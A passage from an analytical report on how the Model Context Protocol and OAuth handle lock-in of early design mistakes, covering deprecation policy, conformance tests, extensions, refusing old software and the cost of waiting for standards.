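The available evidence of adoption concerns software makers. Four official SDKs supported the July revision on release day. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* reports that cloud platforms and tool makers announced support within days, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes a gradual rollout across Claude products. But developers have to install the new SDK and adapt their servers before the revision reaches users. The previous revision spread slowly at first. Two months after its release, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) still described the older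 June 2025 version as more widely implemented.

Future surveys will also need new methods. Zhou and colleagues identified servers by their replies to the opening message, which the July revision removed. Repeating their survey would probably miss servers that support only the newest version, and so overstate how common older ones are.

### OAuth's own history

OAuth is old enough to show the long-term effects of a weak design choice. OAuth 1.0 had clients sign their requests, but many developers found the signatures hard to get right. The designers of OAuth 2.0 therefore made bearer tokens the normal method and relied on the encrypted connection to protect them.

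Eran Hammer, the lead author of OAuth 2.0, resigned in July 2012, a few months before publication, and withdrew from the list of authors. In the blog post *OAuth 2.0 and the Road to Hell*, Hammer judged the new version less secure than the old one. Hammer also complained that the working group had settled disagreements by adding options, so two products could both follow the standard and still fail to work together. Dick Hardt, who now proposes AAuth as a replacement, finished the document.

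The IETF published its main collection of later security advice, RFC 9700, in January 2025. It deals with two options that had been in the standard since 2012:

- In the password option, the user types their password into the client, which is what OAuth was meant to prevent. RFC 9700 forbids it.
- In the implicit option, the authorization server puts the access token in the browser's address bar, where it can leak. RFC 9700 advises against it.

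OAuth 2.0's implicit and password grants remained in the standard for more than 12 years, although specialists criticized them for much of that time. RFC 9700 advises against both, but a service that still accepts passwords from clients keeps working, and its operator may never read the advice. OAuth 2.1 omits both grants, but it is still a draft.

Bearer tokens have lasted even longer. RFC 9700 recommends tying tokens to a key, and in 2023 the IETF published DPoP, one method for doing this. In September 2026 the OAuth group was still discussing another method, Richer's proposal for signed requests. Hammer had left 14 years earlier, partly over the loss of signatures.

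This is the best evidence here for lock-in, because a respected specialist identified the weakness before publication and an alternative already existed. It may still fail Liebowitz and Margolis's test. Signatures had put developers off OAuth 1.0, and if fewer services had adopted a safer standard, more people might have kept handing out their passwords. OAuth 2.0 also displaced OAuth 1.0 within a few years, even though large websites had already built on the older version. An established standard can lose its place to one that is easier to use, but safety alone has been a weaker reason to switch.

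MCP benefited from starting late. Its first authorization framework used OAuth 2.1, so it required PKCE from the start and never offered the password or implicit grants. But it also inherited OAuth's bearer tokens.

### Deprecation periods

Until 2026 the MCP project had no rule for retiring a feature. In March 2025 the maintainers replaced HTTP+SSE, an early method of sending messages over the web, and described it as deprecated, but gave no date for removing it. Companies that ran large implementations told a maintainers' meeting in New York that supporting old versions indefinitely was "corrosive tech debt".

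The policy that came with the July revision works as follows.

1. Someone proposes to deprecate a feature, gives the reason and describes what developers should use instead. A replacement must already be in the specification or arrive in the same revision.
2. If the maintainers agree, they mark the feature as deprecated in the next revision. The leading SDKs must then warn developers who use it.
3. The feature stays for at least 12 months after that revision comes out. If attackers are exploiting it, or someone has published a security advisory, and no other fix exists, the maintainers can shorten this to 90 days.
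4. The core maintainers may then remove it, but they don't have to.

The policy gives operators time to plan, which makes them more likely to accept a removal, but it also slows corrections. The maintainers removed batching three months after adding it, which the new rules would normally forbid. The policy document mentions a possible remedy from Kubernetes, a system for running programs in data centres. Its developers label features as experimental at first and can retire experimental features sooner. MCP's maintainers have left that question for later.

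Developers who rely on a feature may also miss a 12-month warning of its removal. The maintainers have not yet decided how long an SDK must support each revision. If an SDK supports only the newest revision, a developer who updates every 18 months could skip every version that carries the warning and find the feature already removed.

HTTP+SSE will be an early test of lock-in. The register of deprecated features (Model Context Protocol, 2026) makes it eligible for removal three months after the deprecation policy became final, although the release announcement promised a year. The register lists no removals so far.

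### Conformance tests

A conformance test is a program that checks whether software follows a specification. Under Model Context Protocol's *Require Conformance Tests for Standards Track SEPs to Reach Final Status*, most changes to the protocol's behaviour now need such a test before they become final. Whoever proposes a change must match each "must" and "should" in it to a test or explain why there is none. Top-tier SDKs must pass every test, and second-tier SDKs must pass 80%. The official Ruby SDK reached the top tier with a full score (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

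These tests should help with mistakes like those that Zhou and colleagues found, because many developers rely on an SDK to handle OAuth. But they rate the SDK, not the servers developers build with it. A developer could use an SDK that passes every test, leave authorization off and still follow the specification.

Tests of complete systems come closer to what customers use. The OpenID Foundation's *Call for participation* invites companies to test clients, gateways and servers together, including a case where one organization's agent calls another organization's MCP server. The accounts office could ask its suppliers for such test results, but the companies that volunteer are probably not the ones with open servers.

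### Extensions outside the core

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol can also keep new features out of the core specification until people have used them. Tasks, a feature for long-running jobs, entered the core as an experiment in November 2025. By the following July, the maintainers had redesigned it and moved it into an extension, which clients and servers can adopt separately. The protocol has five final proposals on its extensions track and a separate policy for how extensions develop.

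Optional extensions make mistakes easier to undo, because removing a poor one affects only the software that adopted it. But being optional is a drawback for security features such as Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which needs support from every party. If the maintainers put every improvement in an extension, the core could stay weak for years while each vendor advertised a different set of extensions.

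### Refusing old software

The fastest way to change deployed software may be for other software to refuse to connect to it. In 2020 the makers of the main web browsers began to refuse connections that used TLS 1.0 and 1.1, two old versions of the web's encryption standard. Website operators who had ignored years of advice then had to upgrade or lose visitors.

MCP already lets a server reject requests that use a protocol version it doesn't support, because each request now includes its version number. If the payments server rejected every version before July 2026, its customers would have to update their clients. But the client reports its own version, so it could send the July version number and still skip the issuer check. The payments server couldn't detect this, because the check takes place between the client and the authorization server.

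Pressure from clients on servers would address more of the weaknesses found in the surveys. The makers of a few popular clients could refuse to use remote tools that change data without requiring authentication, or show a warning first. This would require no change to the specification. Many small servers, including some harmless ones, would stop working for ordinary users, and a handful of companies would set the rules for everyone else. Announcing the date several months ahead would reduce the damage, as it did with the browsers.

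### The cost of waiting

Standards bodies could avoid locking in early mistakes by waiting until agents are better understood, but companies will keep deploying agents in the meantime. They will design their own ways of authorizing and auditing agents, which nobody outside will be able to check.

Before OAuth was common, some sites asked users for their passwords to other services, a practice developers call the password anti-pattern. Parecki (2026), in *Evolution, not Revolution*, illustrates it with Yelp and the Facebook of around 2010. Each company that did this had solved its own problem without a standard.

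Something similar is happening in an area that the MCP specification does not cover. MCP forbids a server from passing the client's token on to the service behind it, but in 2025 it offered no standard way to get another. *MCP's identity crisis* (peteski22, 2025) shows the result in an official server from Grafana, which makes monitoring software. The operator pastes a long-lived service account key into a configuration file. Grafana's developers chose this static key even though they know a good deal about security.

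Publishing a design also opens it to criticism that a private design would be unlikely to get. Parecki found the main flaw in MCP's first authorization framework in eight days because the text was public, and the maintainers fixed it in 12 weeks. If 50 vendors had each built a private scheme in March 2025, some would have made the same mistake, and their customers might still not know about it.

How long it is worth waiting depends on how hard a choice is to reverse. The maintainers can tighten a check in a later revision, which makes every client that updates safer. They have more reason to wait with something like Hardt's missions, since few people have used them and an early design would be mostly guesswork. But nobody can add missing facts to audit records afterwards. If a 2028 standard requires each record to name the person who approved a new bank account, the accounts office will still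 be unable to say who approved the accounts it added in 2026.
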